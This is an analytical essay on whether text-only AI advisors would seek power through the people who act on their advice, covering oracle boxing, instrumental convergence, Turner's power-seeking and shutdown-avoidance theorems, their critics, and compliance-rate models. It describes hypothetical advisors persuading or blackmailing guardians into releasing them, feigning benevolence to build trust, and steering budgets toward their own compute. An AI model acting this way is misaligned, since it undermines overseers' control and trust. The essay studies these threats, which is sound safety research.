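# Power-seeking by AI advisors through the people who act on their advice

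## An AI that can only give advice

An AI advisor is an AI system that can affect the world only through text that people read and act on. It has no robot body, bank account or control over other machines. AI safety researchers have discussed such systems for decades, often under the older name "oracle", meaning an advisor that answers questions. Much of that discussion is about whether an AI system with a goal would seek power, in the form of resources and influence, as a means to that goal, and whether limiting the system to text would prevent this.

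Suppose the director of a manufacturing company consults an AI advisor. The advisor recommends a supplier for a key component and one of the shortlisted candidates for head of operations. It also proposes a computing budget for the coming year, part of which will pay for running the advisor itself. The director finds the recommendations sensible, signs the contract, makes the hire and approves the budget. An autonomous agent, an AI system that can act without a person in between, could have placed the order and moved the money directly. Here the director took those steps and could have refused. How much does that difference matter?

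A director can always ignore the advice of an AI that can only advise, which is the common-sense reason to think the restriction matters a great deal. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, replies that this freedom is "a property of a single exchange", while safety has to hold over a whole relationship. A director who checked the first ten recommendations and found them good has less reason to check the eleventh. The advisor's messages also shape what the director believes about suppliers, candidates and budgets, and therefore what the director expects to lose by refusing. Persuasion here means changing what a person believes or does through messages, whether honest or manipulative, so both accurate and invented sales figures count if they change the director's mind.

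### The oracle proposal and its weak point

The idea of making a powerful AI safe by confining it is older than the use of the word "oracle" for such a system. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credits an early version to Eric Drexler, who held that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought physical confinement would fail. He described a prisoner locked in a house with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some years of the prisoner's time, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

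The thought experiment leaves out what the advice would be and why the masters would take it. It also relies on the human reader's natural desire to leave the house, but a machine would need some other reason to leave.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the confinement idea its fullest early treatment in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. (The *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, credits Bostrom with the name.) They worried that a superintelligent system might have flawed goals and great power to pursue them. Solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they considered the oracle as a narrower alternative. In the tradition that followed, as Oberman describes it, designers restrict the system's interface and leave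 its internals alone, on the reasoning that a system unable to act cannot act against anyone, whatever its goals.

The 2012 paper did not present this as a complete solution. It discussed physical security, or "boxing", and also the possibility that the oracle would use social engineering, which in computer security means getting a person to grant access that the technology blocks. A boxed oracle could get out by persuading the person who reads its answers to release it.

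Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly boxed AI, which can act only by giving answers, can still affect the world through them. They list ways a capable enough oracle might gain more control, including feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail, and answers whose remote effects lead to its release. In informal role-play experiments, people playing a confined AI have surprisingly often persuaded those playing its guardian to let them out. Oberman sums up the old worry by saying that a persuasive oracle "has an actuator after all". An actuator is a part, such as a motor or a valve, that a machine uses to move something.

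The director's company shows that an AI advisor can gain influence without being released, although most of these authors picture an escape. An advisor has gained a good deal of influence if it has obtained a larger computing budget, a head of operations who likes to consult it and a director who has stopped checking its advice.

### Why a goal would make influence useful

An outcome-directed goal is about how the world turns out, such as "the company sells as many units as possible." A goal like "every sentence in the answer is true" is not outcome-directed, because it is about the text itself.

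The main argument for expecting power-seeking from systems with outcome-directed goals is that power is a means to achieving those goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. It defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), illustrates the reasoning with a chess robot. A robot that has been switched off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to fear death.

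Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual name and form. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals intact, improving one's reasoning, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but hardly anyone feels an urge to do it.

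The argument applies fairly directly to the director's advisor. Its goal might be high sales, low emissions, or full employment in a factory town. These goals call for different suppliers and managers, but a bigger computing budget would help with any of them, and so would a director who follows recommendations without much checking. An advisor can use the director's trust to get things done, roughly as an agent that acts directly can use money or machinery.

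Bostrom attached qualifications to the thesis, and two of them bear on advisors. The first is that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has difficulty getting them or cannot turn them into anything useful. A defender of text-only systems could say that an advisor is in this position, since everything it gains has to come through somebody else's decision. The second is that an agent may behave well because good behavior is, for the moment, the best route to its goal, and it would stop as soon as its situation changed. The director would therefore see the same long record of excellent advice from an advisor that shares the company's aims and from one that is building trust for later use.

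The convergence argument gives no reason to expect an advisor with no goal about outcomes to seek influence. If a system's only goal is that the sentences it writes be true, the director's trust is of no use to it, because trust does not make a sentence any truer. Such a system can still do harm if it is wrong, if a malicious person asks it for something dangerous, or if its readers lose the habit of thinking for themselves. A goal of predicting correctly may still give a system a reason to influence events, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, a prediction that a stock will rise can prompt investors to bid up the price.

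### The advisor's choices as a decision process

To go beyond examples, researchers need a model in which "useful for the goal" has an exact meaning. Most use the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (in which AI systems learn from rewards), divides the world into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. The director is therefore part of the advisor's environment, along with the factory and the bank.

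An MDP has four ingredients:

- The *states* are the situations that can arise. In the example, a state records the company's contracts, staff and budget, and also how willing the director currently is to follow advice.
- The *actions* are what the agent can do. For an advisor, every action is a message.
- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. They depend on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" means. If the director remembers a bad recommendation from last spring, that memory has to be part of the present state.
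- The *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step, and it represents the goal.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, which here means choosing a message to send. One compares policies by adding up the rewards each is expected to bring, counting later rewards for less. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. A patient agent has a γ close to 1.

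An invented example shows how patience can change an advisor's recommendation. Suppose the advisor's reward each quarter is the number of units, in thousands, that the company sells. If the director adopts a modest computing budget, sales stay at 10 every quarter. A larger budget takes money from marketing at first but later pays for much more analysis by the advisor, so sales are 6 in the first quarter and 12 in every quarter after that. With a discount factor of 0.5, the modest budget is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20, and the larger one is worth 6 + 6 + 3 + … = 18. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 100 and 114. An advisor with a discount factor above two thirds therefore does better by recommending more computing for itself, even though its reward depends only on sales.

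In this example the director might be delighted, since sales go up. But the extra computing becomes a problem when the advisor's reward diverges from the director's interests, because it then serves a goal that the director does not share.

The director may also refuse. The compliance rate, ε (epsilon), is the share of occasions on which the human follows the message instead of doing what they would have done anyway. Suppose the director follows the advisor one time in four and otherwise chooses the modest budget. For the patient advisor, recommending the larger budget is now worth three quarters of 100 plus one quarter of 114, or 103.5. Its advantage over recommending the modest budget has fallen from 14 to 3.5, but it is still the better recommendation. This assumes that the advisor loses nothing when the director refuses. If the director would replace an advisor that asked for too much,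 recommending the modest budget could easily be better.

Oberman uses the compliance rate to place oracles and agents on one scale. At a rate of 0, the oracle's messages change nothing, and it is fully boxed. At a rate of 1, the oracle is in effect a direct agent that acts through the human. Real advisors fall somewhere between these two extremes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's model is simpler still. The oracle starts just after someone has asked it a question, and it chooses one output from a list. Most outputs end the process, but the model assumes that at least one leads to the oracle's release and that release brings the highest possible reward. Any intelligent oracle in this situation therefore picks an output that frees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose these assumptions deliberately because they were testing designs for safer oracles, and a design that holds up in the worst case should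 hold up in easier ones. This is a sound way to test a safeguard, but it gives no evidence that an actual advisor would have such a reward or could find a message that frees it.

### Incentive, means and danger

Those two assumptions are better treated as open questions. Does an advisor with an outcome-directed goal have an incentive to gain influence over people, and can it gain that influence through text alone? If the answer to both is yes, is the advisor as dangerous as an autonomous agent with the same goal?

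An advisor's incentive to seek power depends on its reward and discount factor, and researchers can work out much of it mathematically. Alexander Turner and co-authors, for instance, use a quantity they call POWER to measure how useful a state is across many possible goals. The advisor's means of gaining power depend on how often people follow its advice, how far a message can shift their beliefs, and whether they come to rely on the advisor more as they use it. Researchers have to measure these facts because they can't derive them mathematically.

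An AI advisor can have an incentive to seek power but no means of doing so, for example if nobody reads its reports. An advisor can also have the means without the incentive, as a doctor might. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, gives the example of a doctor who controls access to prescription drugs and is also the expert through whom patients understand their own health. This position creates a potential for disempowerment in every consultation, but whether the patient actually loses anything depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest, as the patient sees it. A widely trusted AI advisor would hold a similar position whatever its goals were.

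The comparison with an autonomous agent is harder to settle, because relying on a person both limits the AI's power and adds to it. The director is slow, may balk at a strange request, and leaves emails and signatures that others can inspect. An agent acting directly could avoid all of these limits. But the director also has legal authority, an established reputation and the loyalty of the staff, which a computer program would struggle to obtain. A central question in the long-running debate over "tool AI" is whether companies would keep using a system that only advises when a rival's system can act. Vinge expected competition to favor the less restricted and more dangerous machines.

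## What the power-seeking theorems prove about agents that act directly

Omohundro and Bostrom supported their claims about power-seeking with examples, such as Omohundro's chess robot, but examples can't show how many goals make power useful. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) held an environment fixed, varied the goal, and worked out when most goals make it best to gain power.

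The power-seeking theorems are about agents that act directly. Suppose the director's company stops consulting an advisor and authorizes an autonomous purchasing agent to sign contracts. Today the agent can go "left" by signing a permanent contract with one supplier, which puts the company in end state L, or "right" by starting a one-quarter trial with two other suppliers. During the trial, the company is in a state called the hub. Next quarter, the agent signs permanently with one of the two, which puts the company in end state r1 or r2. Starting the trial rules out L, and nobody can undo a permanent contract.

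### Measuring power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner and colleagues begin with an MDP that has states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards. Each policy produces a *state visit distribution*, a list of how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. The entry for a state is the sum, over all steps t, of γ^t times the probability that the agent is there at step t. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going left gives 1 discounted visit to the start state and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 to L. Going right and then choosing r1 gives 1 to the start state, 0.9 to the hub and 8.1 to r1. Both lists add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ).

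A goal is represented as a reward for each state. A policy's value under that goal is the sum of each entry in its visit distribution multiplied by the reward for that state. The optimal value of a state, written V*, is the highest value any policy can achieve from there. The agent's options at a state are the visit distributions it can produce from that state. It has three options at the start, two at the hub and one at L.

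On this view, a powerful position is one from which an agent could do well at many different goals. Turner and colleagues therefore average the optimal value over a distribution D of possible reward functions R, and make two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front converts it to an average reward per step.

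Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent in L earns a discounted total of 10 times L's reward. Subtracting the present step's reward leaves 9 times L's reward, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/9, gives L's reward itself. The POWER of L is the average of that reward, 1/2. From the hub, the agent can choose the higher of r1 and r2, which averages 2/3, so the hub's POWER is 2/3, more than L's.

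An action seeks POWER only relative to another action, when it leads on average to states with more POWER than the other action does. Turner's explanatory post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives the example of a clown who steals millions from organized crime and then burns the money. The clown gained POWER by stealing the money and lost most of it by burning the money.

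### Six goals for the purchasing agent

A position can have high POWER without most goals favoring it, so the goals need a separate count. Suppose the three end states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 per quarter in some order, while the start and the hub have none. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and each assignment is a different goal. With γ = 0.9, the two options are worth the following amounts:

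| Reward for L | Reward for r1 | Reward for r2 | Value of left | Best value of right | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 40.5 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 90 | 40.5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 45 | 81 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 45 | 81 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 81 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 81 | Right |

Right is optimal for four of the six goals, or two thirds. This share of goals is a different quantity from the hub's POWER of 2/3, which is an average reward. The agent goes left only if L has the highest reward of the three. None of these goals includes flexibility or trials. Right is optimal more often because it leads to more of the possible endings.

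The result depends on how patient the agent is, because the trial delays the permanent contract by a quarter. With a discount factor of 0.4, an agent whose goal gives 5 to L and 10 to r1 does better by taking the 5 immediately. At that discount factor, right is optimal for only two of the six goals. If the agent is patient enough to disregard the delay, any three different rewards make right optimal for two thirds of the goals.

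A move that keeps more endings reachable is best for a larger share of goals. Turner's post describes a tic-tac-toe position in which five moves end the game at once and a sixth leaves five other final boards reachable. If every final board is equally likely to have the highest reward, the sixth move is best for half of all goals, and each of the others is best for a tenth.

### The symmetry argument

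These shares depend on the choice of goals. If the distribution D contains only the goal "reach L", then L has the most POWER and left is always optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore consider each goal, or distribution over goals, together with all its permutations, meaning every version that assigns the same rewards to the states in a different order. They call this family an *orbit*, and they compare two states by counting how many of its members give each one more POWER.

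In the purchasing example, at least as many distributions give the hub more POWER than L as give L more POWER than the hub. If L has more POWER under some distribution, swapping the rewards of L and r1 produces a distribution under which the hub has more, because r1 now has the high rewards that L had and the agent can reach r1 from the hub. Different distributions remain different after the swap, so each distribution that gives L more POWER is matched by its own distribution that gives the hub more.

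The general theorem extends this result from L and the hub to any two states where the options at one (the richer state) contain a copy of the options at the other (the poorer state). This means that swapping some of the labels turns every option at the poorer state into an option at the richer one. In each orbit, the richer state then has more POWER than the poorer one for at least as many members as the other way around. Similarly, if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second.

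These results hold for every discount factor, but they require an exact match, including in timing. The purchasing agent's choice doesn't meet that requirement because of the one-quarter delay. Turner and colleagues prove a theorem for fully patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward. This theorem is much easier to apply because it compares only where the agent can end up.

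The theorems' main application is shutdown. An agent that is switched off stays off, so shutdown is a single end state, while an agent that keeps running can usually reach many others. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost goes to a "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of different endings. For most permutations of any reward function, a fully patient player should avoid the ghost, even though most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

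Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others in their environment. They also say they have no formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else. And sometimes the choice with less POWER is better for most goals. In a counterexample from Turner's post, which uses a skewed distribution of rewards, a path that leaves no further choices is better for about 91 percent of goals than a path that leaves one further choice. This can happen because POWER averages the size of the best available reward across goals, so a few goals with a lot to gain can raise it without changing which path is best for the majority.

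### Agents that are not optimal, and agents that people train

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument doesn't need optimality, which no real system achieves in a complicated environment. It needs a decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning that rearranging its goal, or another setting that controls it, can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

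Suppose n such rearrangements each turn any goal that favors the smaller set into one that favors the larger set, and no two ever produce the same goal. Then at least n goals favor the larger set for each goal that favors the smaller, so among the permuted goals that favor either set, at least n/(n + 1) favor the larger one. A larger set made up of n copies of the smaller one typically allows n such rearrangements. The table above shows the case n = 2. Swapping L's reward with r1's or r2's in each of the two goals that favor left produces the four goals that favor right.

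The condition covers some very simple procedures. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples picks an ending at random. Another reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. Both "tend to" survive in the theorem's sense, although neither wants anything. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that runs into the ghost whatever its settings, because that procedure isn't retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because methods that people can direct to many tasks are more useful.

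In May 2023, Turner added a note to the explanatory post calling the original theory correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Turner's objection is that the theory treats the reward function as the agent's goal. As Turner and Tadepalli had explained in a footnote, reward is a signal that modifies a neural network during training, and a network trained this way need not end up pursuing reward. Knowing what most reward functions favor may therefore tell us little about what a trained system will do.

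Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, distinguish an agent's goal from its training reward. They assume training gives the agent some goal, and they consider every goal under which its behavior in training would have been optimal. They call these goals the *training-compatible goal set*. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit the agent's behavior in training. When experimenters later put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

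Suppose the trained agent faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Rearranging the rewards of these new states doesn't change its past behavior, so every rearranged goal is still compatible with training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. In this model the agent gets the reward for shutdown only once but the reward for the other state repeatedly, so after the swap it is better to carry on.

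The swap works if the discounted visits to the other state add up to more than one. For example, if the agent reaches a state on the fifth step and never leaves, the visits add up to about 2 with a discount factor of 0.8, which is enough, but only to about 0.8 with a discount factor of 0.7. If n states meet this condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, so with nine such states, at least 90 percent do.

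Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, the most important of which are that the agent learns a goal, that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely, and that the new situation shares no states with training. However, a purchasing agent that moved into a new market would still see invoices and delivery dates much like the old ones, and what it had learned about those would limit which goals it could plausibly have.

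### How much the theorems predict

None of these results gives the probability that a particular AI system will seek power. Estimating that probability requires specifying how likely each goal is, but "most" in the theorems gives every permutation equal weight. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this leaves out the designers, who choose rewards and training data with some care. The useful question is what will happen given those choices.

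Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with a person who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. The person values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most permutations of the values favor a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

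Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argued that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar go further by letting training rule out many goals. But they assume without evidence that the remaining goals are equally likely, and Thorstad's example calls that assumption into question. Until someone provides evidence for it, figures like two thirds or 90 percent are best read as shares of a list of goals.

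Thorstad also objects that the theorems' conclusions depend on how one lists the states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most goals favor going there, which would make the danger easy to fix. A defender could answer that any sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike. But in that case, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

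The purchasing example has the same weakness. If the agent could file the contract with L in any of ten differently colored folders, and each folder counted as its own end state, ten of the twelve end states would lie to the left. A patient agent would then go left for five sixths of the permuted goals. To use the theorems, one has to argue that the agent's possible goals are likely to depend on the differences between the states. This seems quite plausible for shutdown, since most goals, like the chess robot's, need the system to be running. But that is Omohundro's argument, which depends little on counting end states.

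Thorstad also questions how strong a conclusion the theorems would support, even if one accepted the counting. Bostrom's thesis makes two claims, that power would help with many goals and that many agents are likely to pursue it. The first does not imply the second. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity needs a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A proof that agents tend to keep their options open, or to avoid shutdown, establishes much less than this.

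This criticism seems right about catastrophe, but the director has a smaller problem. A system can gain control over a company's budget without disempowering humanity, and the more modest claim about pursuit would be enough to cover that case.

Thorstad's 2024 paper adds that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to take moral reasons into account. Language models already reproduce many human moral judgments. When Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This is decent evidence that such a system understands the objection, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity. Thorstad accepts that understanding is different from motivation.

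*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited version of the claim without relying on discounted rewards or MDPs. Tarsney describes a position by its *lotteries*, the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent could bring about from there. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

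Real choices seldom look like this, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking all possible positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The proof uses two positions, described here with four possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each.

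An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster does better in the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, than in the second, where its chance of doing so is five in six. An agent that wants only one particular outcome does better in the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is one in two, than in the first, where it is one in three. We can't say which position most agents would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

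Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost with certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find that power attractive, unless the drawbacks of seeking it are very large or the agent can expect to do very well without it. In a world with many competing agents and no prospect of that much power, the convergence claim may be of little use for predicting what agents will do. The purchasing agent, which signs contracts for one company, is clearly in that situation.

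### What the theorems assume about rewards and actions

In Turner's theorems, the reward attaches to states of the world, so the goals are outcome-directed. The purchasing agent receives a reward of 10 each quarter because the company has a certain supplier, regardless of how the company got that supplier. If the agent's reward depended only on filling in today's order form correctly, the two extra endings on the right would give it no reason to go right.

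Turner and Tadepalli's work on the video game Montezuma's Revenge shows how much the result depends on this choice. They consider a player that takes whichever first move has the highest reward attached to it. Four of the five possible moves are not "down", so at least four fifths of the permuted rewards favor one of those four. The same theorem applies, but the result no longer depends on where the moves lead or how much power they bring. Tarsney likewise leaves aside agents with preferences about their own actions, such as a dislike of seeking power.

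The theorems also assume that the environment responds to the agent's actions in a fixed way. When the purchasing agent chooses "right", the trial begins, whereas an advisor that recommends the trial gets one only if the director agrees. Turner and colleagues do allow an action to lead to different states with certain probabilities, but they warn that irregular randomness can break the match between sets of options that their proofs require.

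An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense even if it needs other people's agreement. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza, as long as the others keep deferring.

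## The theorems applied to an advisor whose only actions are messages

Suppose the director shuts down the purchasing agent and goes back to consulting an advisor. The company still has to choose between signing with L and starting the trial (the hub), which leads to r1 or r2. The advisor can't sign anything, but it can write "sign with L" or "start the trial", and then the director decides.

For the advisor, this is still a process with states, actions and transition probabilities. Let T(s′|s, a) be the chance that the company moves from state s to state s′ when the director takes action a. Let h(a|s, m) be the chance that the director, in state s, responds to message m with action a. The chance that message m moves the company from s to s′ is then

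T′(s′|s, m) = Σₐ h(a|s, m) × T(s′|s, a)

where the sum runs over everything the director might do. If the director starts the trial three times in ten when advised to, and otherwise signs with L, the message "start the trial" leads to the hub with probability 0.3 and to L with probability 0.7.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, use the same construction, which they call the machine's MDP, to work out when a system should advise a driver or a doctor. It is an MDP provided the director's response depends only on the present state and the message, because the next state then does too. The power-seeking theorems therefore apply to it unchanged, with messages in place of contracts. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that an agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the right MDP, so the modeler isn't free to choose it. On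 that view, an advisor and a purchasing agent in the same company face different MDPs, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

The advisor can't reach any state that the director couldn't, because T′ is a weighted average of the effects of the director's own actions. Any plan for sending messages amounts to some plan of action for the director, possibly a random one. For every goal, the advisor can therefore do no better than an agent that controlled the director's actions directly, so its POWER is no greater than that agent's.

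Oberman makes one exception, for advice that guides people in more detail than they could manage alone. A driver following turn-by-turn directions may reach a place they could not have found on their own. The formula can cover this case if "follow the written route" counts as one of the driver's actions.

### Why the best advice can differ from the best decision

The simplest response rule comes from operations research. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, start with a person who has a baseline policy, meaning what they would do without advice. An algorithm then recommends another policy. At each step the person follows the recommendation with probability ε, the compliance rate, and otherwise falls back on the baseline:

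effective policy = ε × recommendation + (1 − ε) × baseline

They call the problem of finding the best recommendation under this rule an *adherence-aware MDP* and show that one can solve it as an ordinary MDP with suitably mixed transitions and rewards. They aim to help the person, so the reward measures what the person wants, but the calculation is the same for an advisor with any other goal.

One of their examples has five states, and they suggest a medical reading of it. A doctor's usual treatment earns nothing in the next period and 1 in every period after that. A new treatment earns 0.1 in the next period and then the same 1 per period if the doctor manages it correctly. However, the doctor isn't used to it, and under the baseline policy mismanages it and earns −1 in every later period.

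With a discount factor of 0.5, the new treatment is worth 0.55 to a fully compliant doctor and the usual one is worth 0.50. If the doctor follows only half of the recommendations, recommending the new treatment is worth 0.275, because a doctor who accepts the first recommendation may then ignore the second. The new treatment is the better recommendation only if compliance is above 0.95, or above about 0.9995 with a discount factor of 0.99. An advisor should therefore recommend the usual treatment to almost any real doctor, even though the new treatment is still the best decision.

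The effect also appears in less contrived problems. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a machine that wears out, with an operator who by default never repairs it. For compliance rates of 0.88 and above, the best repair plan was also the best advice. At lower rates, recommending that plan lowered the return by up to 13 percent compared with better advice.

This matters for power-seeking because power is usually valuable because of the later choices it allows. The hub is valuable to the purchasing agent because the agent will make the next choice itself, but an advisor that gets the company to the hub still has to persuade the director again at the next choice.

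### The supplier choice with a director who may refuse

An invented version of the supplier choice shows how much this matters. The rewards for L, r1 and r2 are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and the advisor is patient enough that only the final contract counts. Without advice, the director's default is to sign with L, or with r1 if a trial is under way. The director follows each recommendation with probability ε and otherwise takes the default.

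It is easiest to start at the hub. Let L, r1 and r2 also stand for the three rewards. Recommending r1 leads to r1 for certain, since that is the default anyway. Recommending r2 leads to r2 with probability ε and to r1 otherwise. With the better of these two messages, the hub is worth

H = r1 + ε × max(0, r2 − r1)

At the start, recommending L gives L for certain, while recommending the trial gives εH + (1 − ε)L. The difference is ε(H − L), so the trial is the better recommendation exactly when H is greater than L.

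Because L is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given H is H itself. The overall probability that recommending the trial is optimal is therefore the average of H. The average of r1 is 1/2 and the average of max(0, r2 − r1) is 1/6, which gives

probability that recommending the trial is optimal = 1/2 + ε/6

The advisor's gain from giving the best advice, compared with saying nothing, is ε × max(0, H − L). Averaging max(0, H − L) over L gives H²/2, so the next step is to find the average of H². Expanding the square gives three terms:

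- r1² averages 1/3.
- 2ε × r1 × max(0, r2 − r1) averages ε/12, because r1 × max(0, r2 − r1) averages 1/24.
- ε² × max(0, r2 − r1)² averages ε²/12.

These add up to (4 + ε + ε²)/12. Halving the total and multiplying by ε gives

average gain from the best advice = ε(4 + ε + ε²)/24

At full compliance this is 1/4, which is correct because the best of three such rewards averages 3/4 and the default, L, averages 1/2.

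Even without r2, replacing L with r1 whenever r1 is better would add ε/6 on average. The rest of the gain, ε²(1 + ε)/24, comes from having a further choice at the hub.

| Compliance rate ε | Probability that recommending the trial is optimal | Average gain from the best advice | Share of the gain due to the choice at the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.099 | 16% |
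| 0.1 | 0.517 | 0.017 | 3% |

Reducing compliance from 1 to 0.1 removes about 93 percent of the average gain, but it changes the best opening message for only 15 percent of goals. An advisor that people rarely follow would therefore mostly push the same way as a direct agent with the same goal, but it would have much less to gain by doing so. Low compliance does occur in practice. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71 percent of the time.

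A small penalty for giving advice can cancel a small gain from it. Chen and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the reward each time the system gives advice, because constant advice is annoying, so the system advises only when its advice is worth at least that much. Suppose the advisor loses 0.1 in reward for recommending the trial, perhaps because a pushy advisor risks losing its job. At a compliance rate of 0.1, the trial isn't worth recommending under any goal, since the gain can never exceed ε. At full compliance, it is worth recommending for about 57 percent of goals.

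The advisor's gain in POWER shrinks even faster as compliance falls. The hub's POWER is the average of H, or 1/2 + ε/6, and L's POWER is 1/2. Recommending the trial gets the company to the hub only with probability ε, so it raises the advisor's expected POWER by ε × ε/6, or ε²/6. A tenfold drop in compliance cuts this gain a hundredfold. The gain is proportional to ε² because the director has to comply twice, first by starting the trial and then by taking the advisor's side about how to end it.

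Chen and colleagues also let the probability of compliance vary with both the state and the advice. If the director follows the advice to start a trial with probability ε₁ and the advice at the hub with probability ε₂, the formulas become 1/2 + ε₂/6 for the probability and ε₁(4 + ε₂ + ε₂²)/24 for the gain. A director who is reluctant to start trials makes the recommendation less valuable to the advisor but doesn't change which recommendation is best.

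### What is left of the symmetry argument

For the purchasing agent, relabeling L as r1 gave the exact match between options that the theorem for direct agents requires. With a compliance rate below 1, recommending L still leads to L for certain, but recommending the trial leads only to mixtures, such as L with probability 1 − ε and r1 with probability ε. Relabeling can't turn a certain outcome into a mixture, so the options that follow from recommending the trial no longer include a copy of the one that follows from recommending L. The theorem of Turner and colleagues therefore doesn't cover this choice.

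A weaker result still holds, that recommending the trial is optimal for at least half of the permuted goals at any compliance rate above 0. Turner and Tadepalli's simplest theorem needs only one swap of rewards that always reverses the advisor's choice when it favors L, and swapping the rewards of L and r1 does this. If L was worth more than H before the swap, then afterward the hub is worth at least as much as L used to be, and L is worth what r1 used to be, which was no more than H. The trial is therefore the better recommendation after the swap.

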